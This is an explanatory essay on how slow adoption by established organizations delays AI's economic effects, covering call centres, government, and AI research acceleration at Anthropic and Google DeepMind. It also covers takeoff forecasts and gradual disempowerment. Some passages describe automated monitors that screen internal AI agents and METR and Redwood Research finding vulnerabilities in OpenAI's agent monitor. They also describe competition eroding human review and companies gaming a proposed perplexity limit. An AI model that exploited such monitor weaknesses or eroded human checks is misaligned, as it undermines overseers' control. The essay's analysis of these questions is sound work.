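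However, AI can also help by choosing better experiments. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. Google DeepMind reports that two of the agent's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to measure the agent's advantage. But if AI raised the share of successful experiments from one in ten to two in ten, a laboratory would make twice as many discoveries without working any faster.

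Mathematics avoids the laboratory's delay because computers can check formal proofs, but human review may become the next bottleneck. Thang Luong, who leads work on a mathematical agent at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

### Call centres and clinics

Call centres face few of these obstacles. Answering customers' questions rarely requires a professional licence, mistakes are usually easy to correct, and the work already takes place by phone and computer. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. Even so, employment has fallen by only about 2% a year since the peak.

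The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related business services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% rise to 1.68 million. The two findings are compatible, because the Philippine figure covers more than telephone work, and companies in rich countries may be moving jobs there while cutting staff at home. AI might even encourage these moves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. But the job growth may not last. In July, Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) reported that it was slowing while the industry's revenue was still rising.

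Employment is also a poor measure of deployment. The Straits Times cites research in which support staff resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI assistance. If all call centre staff became 15% more productive while their number fell by 5.3%, they would resolve about 9% more issues. A small fall in employment could therefore accompany widespread use of AI. But the head of TaskUs, a large call centre operator, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%. The modest job losses suggest that the industry is still far from savings of that size.

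The law is rarely an obstacle in call centres, so slow deployment is better evidence of inertia there than in medicine. A new call centre firm could let AI agents answer calls without human review as soon as it found a willing client, whereas Doctronic still needed a doctor for every renewal ten months after its agreement with Utah. But weaknesses in the technology could also explain slow change in call centres, and Fortune reports the view that they will sustain the industry. If AI agents still handle angry or confused callers badly, a call centre founded today would need people for those calls too.

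### Public bodies that no rival can replace

A slow tax office has no competitors that could take its taxpayers, and it can't go bankrupt the way a company can. Selection therefore has little effect in government, and most change has to come from existing agencies adapting. Better AI makes reorganizing more worthwhile, but if an agency takes ten years to do it, its services are likely to take about ten years to improve.

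Legislators can still create a new public body beside an old one, but the new body usually has to work with the old one, whereas a new insurer can take an old insurer's customers without its permission. Utah, for example, created an AI policy office that can give a company temporary rules for one to three years, which is how the Doctronic pilot began. But the old body, the state's medical licensing board, kept its authority. In a letter of April 20 (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), it complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's suspension. The two bodies have since formed a joint working group.

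Competition between governments also partly substitutes for selection. Doctronic chose Utah partly because it considered the state's programme for testing AI the most mature, and it has talked to regulators in Arizona. A company can go where the rules suit it, but patients elsewhere have to move or wait for their own state to allow the service. Like an insurer, an agency can also contract work out to an AI-native firm, although it must first satisfy its own purchasing rules.

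When a public agency is slow to use AI in its own work, the delay is inertia. But if a public licensing board is slow to approve other people's AI, the test counts the wait as part of the law, even if the board is slow for the same reasons as any other old organization. *D*(*y*) for hospitals could therefore be small even if old organizations had caused much of the delay in medicine.

### When slow deployment is evidence of inertia

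Slow deployment in a sector can have causes other than inertia. If few hospitals let AI renew prescriptions on its own, they may be rigid, but legal limits on the practice also apply to a young company with no hospital to reorganize. A better test compares old and new firms that do the same work under the same rules. If AI agents settled 80% of claims at new insurers and 20% at old ones, inertia would be a likely cause of the gap. If they settled 20% at both, something other than inertia would probably be slowing deployment. Even this comparison can mislead, because new insurers may choose the customers whose claims are easiest to settle.

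Delays can also overlap, so an organization's inertia may not delay deployment until regulatory approval gets faster. Suppose a hospital needs two years to reorganize around an AI system, and regulators need three years to approve the system. If the hospital reorganizes while it waits for approval, it can start using the system after three years, as soon as a perfectly flexible hospital could, so inertia adds no delay. If it reorganizes only after approval, it starts after five years, and inertia adds two years. If regulators cut the approval period to six months, the hospital that reorganizes early is ready after two years, 18 months later than the flexible one.

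## AI uses that do not wait for established firms

A hospital may wait years for permission to use an AI system, but the company that developed it can use it in its own research immediately. Its engineers use the current model to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next one. If that makes the next model better or gets it finished sooner, the new model speeds up work on its successor. Slow deployment in the wider economy therefore need not slow AI development, unless it leaves developers short of money.

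People call this process recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any use of AI to help build the next model, while others reserve it for a later stage in which AI designs its successors by itself.

AI developers are well placed to reorganize around AI. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has decades of old procedures to replace. Much of their work is programming, which AI does well, and their staff know the models' weaknesses better than any customer. They also get to use each model first. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change of pace. The faster pace becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

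### What AI does inside Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that AI was already radically changing their work. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by Anthropic's measurements, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research. About 30,000 AI agents were active on the main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part of this work that Anthropic measured.

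Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%, so the figure needs an outside check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

Claude also wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Such shares depend on what counts as code. In reports on an earlier Anthropic essay, the headline figure was 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% in The Decoder. The filing also reported that the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. This is a poor measure of the pace of research, because a model may use 200 lines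 where an engineer would use 50, and code for failed experiments counts too.

### How much faster the models improve

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of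 the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Perhaps the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, and part of the recent rise only corrects for that. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure. Models that score well on tasks with clear answers may not do as well on messier work.

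METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. But readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's ability depends on its training compute and on the efficiency of the methods that use it. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

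Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore suggests about ten times as much labour, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes.

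Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about twelvefold, but this agreement is only weak support. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Experiments may explain more of the speed-up than METR allows. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

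software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (R&D compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. With the extra labour alone, progress would rise by only about 46%, since 2<sup>0.55</sup> is about 1.46. By this count, AI labour accounts for a little less than half of the speed-up. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because a developer can spend more on experiments without its main training runs growing faster.

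The attribution is partly a matter of convention, since the company might not have bought the extra compute if AI had not made its researchers more productive. But the distinction matters for inertia because an engineer can start using a new model the same day, while compute costs money, much of which ultimately has to come from customers.

Faster AI research also does little by itself for most of the economy. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* says that even AI that fully designed its own successors could not speed up learning what a drug does over decades of use. Such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change that most people experience. If developers speed up and their customers don't, the gap between what AI can do and what it is used to do grows.

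### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

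About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. This conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's figure of over 90%, which is the share of code written by AI. If an engineer tells an AI agent what to write, rejects its first attempt and accepts its second, AI has written all of the code, but the change still needed a person.

On November 29, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The company may have changed a good deal in the weeks between, Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting its products, or both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research labour to keep a steady pace. AI could supply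 much of that labour without the index rising any faster, and the pace would fall without the AI.

Google is also a much older and larger organization than Anthropic, so the theory of structural inertia predicts that it gains less from AI at first. The contrast fits the prediction, but two companies are far too few to test it. The companies also used different indexes, and Google had no outside team comparable to METR's. If Google's progress really did not speed up, the reason might be that its researchers had less to gain, or less spare compute for testing what the AI produced.

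### Review and approval inside developers

Even a young developer has procedures that can slow its research. In a hypothetical ten-day research cycle, engineers write code for five days, the experiment runs for three, and people spend two reviewing the results and agreeing on what to try next. If AI writes the code 45 times as fast, the cycle still takes 5.1 days, so research goes only about twice as fast. If AI also cuts review to a fifth of a day, the cycle takes 3.3 days and research goes about three times as fast. A new developer would also need the three days for the experiment, so they are not inertia.

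Anthropic has automated at least one kind of approval. According to KSL, software screens every action by the agents on its internal platform before the action takes effect. In August 2026 it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. At one minute per decision, human review would have required about 100,000 full-time reviewers. If an insurer's audit department insists on checking agents' decisions by hand, the insurer can run only as many agents as its staff can check. An AI developer can remove that limit by building its own checker.

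Fast approval can let errors through. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems. A developer that discovers such a problem may have to bring back slower checks, giving up speed for reliability, much as Hannan and Freeman described for organizations in general.

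Developers can also be slow to recognize how fast they are moving. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. A late warning delays the people who are supposed to decide whether the research should continue at that speed, without slowing the research itself.

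So far, these procedures don't seem to be holding developers back much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's details on bottlenecks are redacted, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Researchers told METR of early signs that this could change soon. Until it does, the development cycle will still include people's meetings and disagreements.

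### Whether slow customers slow AI research

Slow deployment could still slow AI research by leaving developers with less revenue to spend on compute. As a rough estimate from Greenblatt's equation, a developer with half the R&D compute it would have had if customers had adopted AI faster makes 27% less software progress, since 0.5<sup>0.45</sup> is about 0.73. If AI agents, which also run on compute, do nearly all the research labour, the developer may have to halve that labour too, and progress falls by half. Smaller training runs would slow it further.

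AI companies' revenue has so far grown fast despite customers' slow adoption. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. The faster a developer's revenue grows, the less time the developer loses if slow customers keep that revenue at half of what it would otherwise be.

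| Yearly growth in revenue | Extra time to reach any given revenue |
|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| 4.7-fold | 5 months |
| 8-fold | 4 months |

The loss is much larger if inertia lowers the growth rate. A developer whose revenue grows fourfold a year instead of eightfold has a quarter as much revenue after two years, and needs a third year to reach the level it would otherwise have had by then. There are signs that growth has become uneven. In December 2026, Fortune wrote that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was reportedly stagnating.

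AI developers' revenue can also grow without much deployment. An insurer pays for its staff's chatbot licences whether or not it reorganizes, and the ChatGPT Enterprise records show use rising steeply at firms that had mostly kept their old ways of working. Inertia therefore slows AI research less for a few years, but customers are unlikely to keep spending more on a product that doesn't raise their profits.

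In the meantime, investors and lenders pay for much of the computing power. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies, which rent computing power to AI developers, were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, an AI developer buys chips with money that the chip maker invested in it. The Bank also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

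When customers such as insurers and hospitals adopt AI slowly, investors' money can hide the effect on AI research at first, but the setback could be sudden and severe if investors withdraw. For example, a developer might spend $30 billion a year on compute, with $10 billion coming from customers and $20 billion from investors. If revenue is 20% lower than expected, the developer loses $2 billion, or 7% of its compute budget, as long as investors keep funding it. If the shortfall drives them away, the budget falls to $8 billion.

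Even then, a developer could protect its research for a while. Chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, so weak demand frees some of them for research. A developer with a strong unreleased model might accept lower sales for a year to finish the next one, but not indefinitely, because it still has to pay for the chips.

### Attackers and slow defenders

Criminals can also use AI to break into computers without waiting for a company to reorganize. One person with an AI agent can attack thousands of organizations without getting a licence, persuading a purchasing committee or satisfying customers.

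The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre had seen no new kinds. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

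Because the defences already exist, much of the harm falls on organizations that are slow to use them. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a security update, and attackers used to need 30 days to exploit the flaw it fixes, so the hospital was safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the hospital is exposed for 15 days, even though it installs updates as quickly as before. This is inertia in Hannan and Freeman's sense, because they judge an organization's speed relative to its environment.

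Some of the 15 days may have causes other than inertia. A hospital may lack the money for security staff, or may need a manufacturer's approval before it updates a medical device. But if most of the wait comes from committees that meet once a month, the hospital's inertia makes the attack possible. The attack does damage in addition to the delay *D*(*y*), and it can harm organizations that don't use AI.

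## What deployment delay means for takeoff forecasts and for society's time to prepare

Forecasters who expect powerful AI in the same year can still disagree by decades about when it will transform the economy. Some think the timing will depend on how quickly organizations change. Others expect the decisive events to happen inside AI companies before most other firms have reorganized, so they have little reason to estimate the deployment delay.

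### Organizations as the speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy and society to be slow, even if AI research speeds up enormously. They think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from using AI, and use was still light when they wrote. An August 2024 study they cited found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

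In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that better AI won't remove the barriers to its spread. They compared these barriers to the ones in air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the costs of not modernizing have become obvious. (They use "deployment" only for releasing an ability in a product, so most of the delay they describe comes after deployment in that sense.)

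Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on how fast existing organizations and institutions adapt. They don't estimate how much sooner an industry could change if new firms replaced the old ones. Replacement would shorten delays caused by old structures, such as those in an insurer's claims department, but it would do little about delays caused by safety testing or law. Air traffic control also has no competitor to replace it. Part of their forecast could therefore hold even if AI-native firms took over most private business.

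Narayanan and Kapoor think recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to prove them wrong. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to it. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization that will, among other things, gather evidence on the prospects of self-improvement. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the transformation more than progress in AI does.

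### Forecasts of what happens inside developers

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in *AI 2027* in which an AI company automates its own research and soon reaches superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Slow adoption by customers hardly matters in this scenario, because the company uses its best models itself. Governments later set up special economic zones where AI-run factories can grow without the usual permits, so a new economy forms beside the old one.

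The same group, the AI Futures Project, later replaced the model behind that scenario with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later. A large part of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. The group did not attribute the change to slower adoption by ordinary firms.

That model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The forecast assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at their current rates. In this model, slow adoption by customers such as banks and hospitals could therefore delay automation only by leaving developers with less money for computing power.

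By November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes AI research vastly more productive without more chips or outside data. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

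Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier Epoch AI podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. AI would surely drive substantial growth by the time it had automated everything, so his timeline has shortened a great deal. If "full automation" means that AI actually does every job, and not just that it is able to, the 2040 date already includes the deployment delay.

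Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as able as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that today's models are worse than people at almost everything and that their weak learning limits their usefulness at work. He has changed his forecast but not his explanation for the small economic effects so far. He expects progress to remain narrow until AI can do AI research. That would then bring as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 and produce systems with general ability.

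### Models of economic growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models both AI's abilities and their economic effects. Investment pays for computing power, which produces more capable AI. The AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid change more expensive than gradual change. A company might pay $1 billion per data centre if it builds one a year, but $1.5 billion each if it orders ten at once, because builders and equipment are scarce. It would therefore spread the work over several years.

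The adjustment costs in *GATE* slow investment across the whole economy, but they don't describe an audit department that refuses to accept an AI agent's decisions. *GATE* also doesn't distinguish old firms from new ones. Raising the adjustment costs could imitate slow incumbents, but the model would not show whether those incumbents eventually adapted or lost their customers.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, an older example, has the same gap. According to Open Philanthropy, its median estimate was that AI would take three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson also warned that economic signs might appear only long after AI had developed dangerous abilities.

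| Forecast | Ability or economic effect | Delay in organizations | Replacement of old firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic and social effects | A main limit | No separate estimate |
| *AI 2027* | Ability first, then effects | Little influence on the decisive steps | Yes, through a new AI-run economy |
| AI Futures Project's later model | Ability | Left out | Left out |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, in either sense | Included only if AI must actually do the work | Not specified |
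| Patel, November 2026 | Ability | Not needed for the forecast | Not needed for the forecast |
| *GATE* | Both | Economy-wide adjustment costs | No separate firms |
| Davidson, 2023 | Mainly ability | One year allowed for changes to workflows | No separate firms |

We therefore can't test most of these forecasts against each other by watching adoption. If only a quarter of firms use AI in 2028, that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account but is little evidence for or against Patel's, which is about what the best models can do.

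### The same ability with three kinds of delay

A hypothetical economy shows how much it matters whether deployment delay stays constant or shrinks as AI improves. At the start of 2028, AI becomes able to raise output by 10%, and the possible gain doubles every two years. In the first case, every firm takes six years to put each advance to use. In the second, firms take six years to put the AI of 2028 to use, but the delay falls by a year with each later doubling, perhaps because better AI does more of the integration.

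In the third case, incumbents always take six years to use each advance, but new firms use it immediately. The new firms start with 1% of the economy's workers and equipment in 2028. The ratio of their share to the incumbents' share grows by 65% a year, the middle rate in the earlier replacement calculation.

| Gain in output | AI able to produce it | Fixed delay | Shrinking delay | New firms take over |
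|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2034 | 2034 | mid-2032 |
| 20% | 2030 | 2036 | 2035 | late 2033 |
| 40% | 2032 | 2038 | 2036 | early 2035 |
| 80% | 2034 | 2040 | 2037 | early 2036 |
| Time from 10% to 80% | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years | 3.7 years |
| Average yearly growth due to AI in that time | 8.6% | 8.6% | 17.8% | 14.4% |

A fixed delay moves the change to a later date without making it more gradual. A shrinking delay makes it steeper, because

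time between two effects = time between the two abilities − fall in the delay.

AI takes two years to go from a possible gain of 10% to one of 20%, but the deployment delay falls by a year over that time, so the actual gains arrive only a year apart. If the delay fell by more than two years, firms would skip the earlier AI because the later one would be in use first.

New firms have a similar effect. The economy-wide delay falls from about 4.6 years at the first gain to 2.2 years at the last because work keeps moving to firms with no delay, even though no incumbent gets faster. Incumbents still have more than three-fifths of the workers and equipment when output is 80% higher, so replacement can speed up economic change well before most old firms have gone.

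### Stored-up ability

Under the fixed delay, AI could raise output by 80% in 2034 but raises it by only 10%. The difference comes from AI capability that the economy isn't yet using, which OpenAI calls a capability overhang. Someone watching only the economy would have seen AI raise output by less than 2% a year between 2030 and 2034. If a new tool then let every firm deploy 2034's AI within a year, output would jump by 64% that year.

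A shrinking deployment delay could turn a slow takeoff in AI ability into a fast economic one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Suppose AI improves gradually enough that it could double output over four years, but the delay falls from five years to two over the same period. The actual doubling then takes one year. Such an acceleration would be highly unusual, since by Davidson's estimates none of the five doublings of world output since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before it.

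In practice, some of the unused AI capability would raise output only slowly. AI can design a house in minutes, but builders still need materials and machines. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold while physical capital and technology stay the same. If firms all reorganized at once, they would also compete for the same chips and experienced staff.

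The main disagreement is over whether the delay shrinks as AI improves. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the barriers lie outside the technology, the delay might stay long for decades. If most of the delay consists of work that AI can do, such as rewriting old software, it should shrink. The large software rewrites of 2026 are evidence that the delay can shrink for technical work, but they didn't require finance and audit departments to agree on new responsibilities.

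In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer continuity with past technologies from AI's gradual effects, since effects can be gradual at first and then speed up. In the example, the economy is identical under fixed and shrinking delays until 2034, so slow effects before then wouldn't show which kind of delay applies. To find out earlier, researchers would have to measure how long firms take to reorganize around successive generations of AI.

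### How society could use the time

The first argument for delay is that AI tools can make mistakes that their developers' tests don't catch. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already recognized the infection.

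Slow adoption limits the harm from such a flaw. Suppose an AI system harms one patient in 1,000, hospitals notice the pattern after 50 patients, and they need another six months to withdraw the system. If hospitals use it for 10,000 patients a month, it harms about 110 people in total. If they use it for a million patients a month, they notice within two days, but it harms about 6,000 people before they can withdraw it.

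Regulators can learn from early failures too. Automated trading was thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices, and regulators responded with curbs such as automatic pauses in trading. Self-driving cars developed over two decades, during which California and federal authorities could compare companies with different attitudes to safety. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor, Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success was causal.

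Slow change is also easier on workers. If AI removes 30% of the jobs in an occupation over ten years, employment falls by about 3.5% a year. If 5% of staff retire or leave each year, employers could manage that without dismissals by not replacing most of them. If the same loss takes two years, employment falls by about 16% a year, and many people lose their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the remaining work to be telling AI what to do and supervising it, which people would have time to learn if change is slow.

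But slow deployment doesn't give everyone more time to prepare. Davidson argues that a slower takeoff in ability gives researchers longer to study AI that resembles later, dangerous systems but isn't yet dangerous. An insurer that is slow to deploy AI gives its claims handlers and the insurance regulator more time, but if AI companies move from one kind of system to the other in six months, safety researchers still have only six months.

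### When regulators are slower than firms

Time helps only if the people who need it can act faster than the problem develops. Suppose legislators take five years from first seeing what a new kind of AI can do to enforcing a rule for it. With the fixed six-year delay, they finish a year before firms put each new kind to use. With the shrinking delay, they finish a year early for the AI of 2028, a year late for the AI of 2032, and two years late for the AI of 2034. Their early success could make legislators overconfident about their timing.

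This is Hannan and Freeman's relative inertia applied to government, but no competitor can replace a slow legislature. Kapoor and colleagues value the stability that institutions provide but also say institutions need serious reforms. Better procedures could help more than extra time. For example, if legislators agree in advance which tests a medical AI must pass, they can apply those tests to the next model instead of starting a new five-year debate.

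A quiet period may also make people less inclined to prepare. Delay postpones job losses and accidents, which voters notice more readily than benchmark scores. In the invented economy, AI still looks like a modest aid to growth in early 2034, even though it could already raise output by 80%. The people who would have to approve emergency measures might then see little reason for them.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, probably for the reason given in the tagline of his discussion with Kokotajlo: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If people learn mainly by seeing AI's effects, delaying those effects also delays their understanding. It is hard to know how much people rely on seeing these effects, but they don't always wait for economic evidence. Public debate about AI risk was intense in the fall of 2026, while measured productivity effects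 remained small.

Delay would also reduce incomes, especially in poor countries. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* models an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks. In its central scenario, slow adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would be without the lag. Each year of faster productive adoption there is worth about $42.6 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of the world's yearly output. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but even a far smaller loss would matter if governments didn't use the extra time to prepare.

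### Competition and human checks

Slow deployment may also fail to keep people in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence step by step, without any AI suddenly seizing power. Companies and governments pay attention to people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, organizations that rely less on people may outcompete the rest, and they will have less reason to serve human interests. A slow transition gives people more time to object, but they may not do so because each step can look too small to be worth fighting.

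Human review of insurance claims shows how competition can do this. Suppose a person can review an AI agent's decision for $15. In one claim in 200, the reviewer catches an error that would cost the customer $5,000, so the review prevents an average of $25 in harm per claim. An insurer that has to pay for all the harm from its errors will keep the review. An insurer that pays for only a fifth of the harm would spend $15 per claim to save $5, so it will drop the review and can charge less than a competitor that keeps it.

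The law can correct this by making insurers pay in full. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that dangerous competition was common in American meatpacking, mining and aviation, and argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. They also think poorly controlled AI will often make too many mistakes to be good business, even without regulation. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where competitors can't rely on a common regulator.

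Liability does less to preserve human checks once the AI becomes reliable. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the $15 check prevents only $2.50 in harm, so even an insurer that pays for every mistake will drop the check. That may be sensible for any single claim, but if every insurer, bank and tax office does the same, people will no longer make many of the decisions that run society, and no company pays for that loss of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* goes beyond ordinary safety problems by addressing this loss.

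One reply is that reliable AI would also help people notice what they were losing. If each system does what its user wants, voters could ask their AI to explain a new policy, and shareholders could use theirs to monitor a company's managers. But this would restore human control only if people still had some power to act on the advice. An AI that faithfully serves an insurer may also correctly advise it to remove the human check because its competitors have done so.

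Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops when something goes wrong, rather than human approval of every decision. They expect such approval to become a formality or to be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". For example, an insurer could have people review 2% of ordinary claims and all unusually large ones. If each review costs $15, checking 2% costs an average of 30 cents per ordinary claim, which a careful insurer can afford much more easily than reviewing every claim. People could still detect and stop errors, although they would no longer make most of the decisions.

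Inertia can preserve human checks for a while, because departments in established firms are reluctant to give them up. But an AI-native firm never had those departments, and if it wins the market, the checks disappear even though no incumbent decided to remove them. Market selection can therefore both shorten the time society has to prepare and weaken human oversight.

### Limits chosen on purpose

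Unplanned delay does not depend on how dangerous a use of AI is. It may keep a useful diagnostic system out of a hospital without restraining an AI company's research or a criminal who uses an AI agent. A deliberate limit can apply to the most dangerous activity and end once safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits on November 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. If such an agreement held AI in the invented economy at its 2032 level for six years, firms would catch up by 2038 even with the fixed delay. No unused ability would remain when AI started improving again, whereas under ordinary inertia the amount of unused ability keeps growing.

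A limit needs a measurement that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, and Kaplan expected the limit to push companies to do this.

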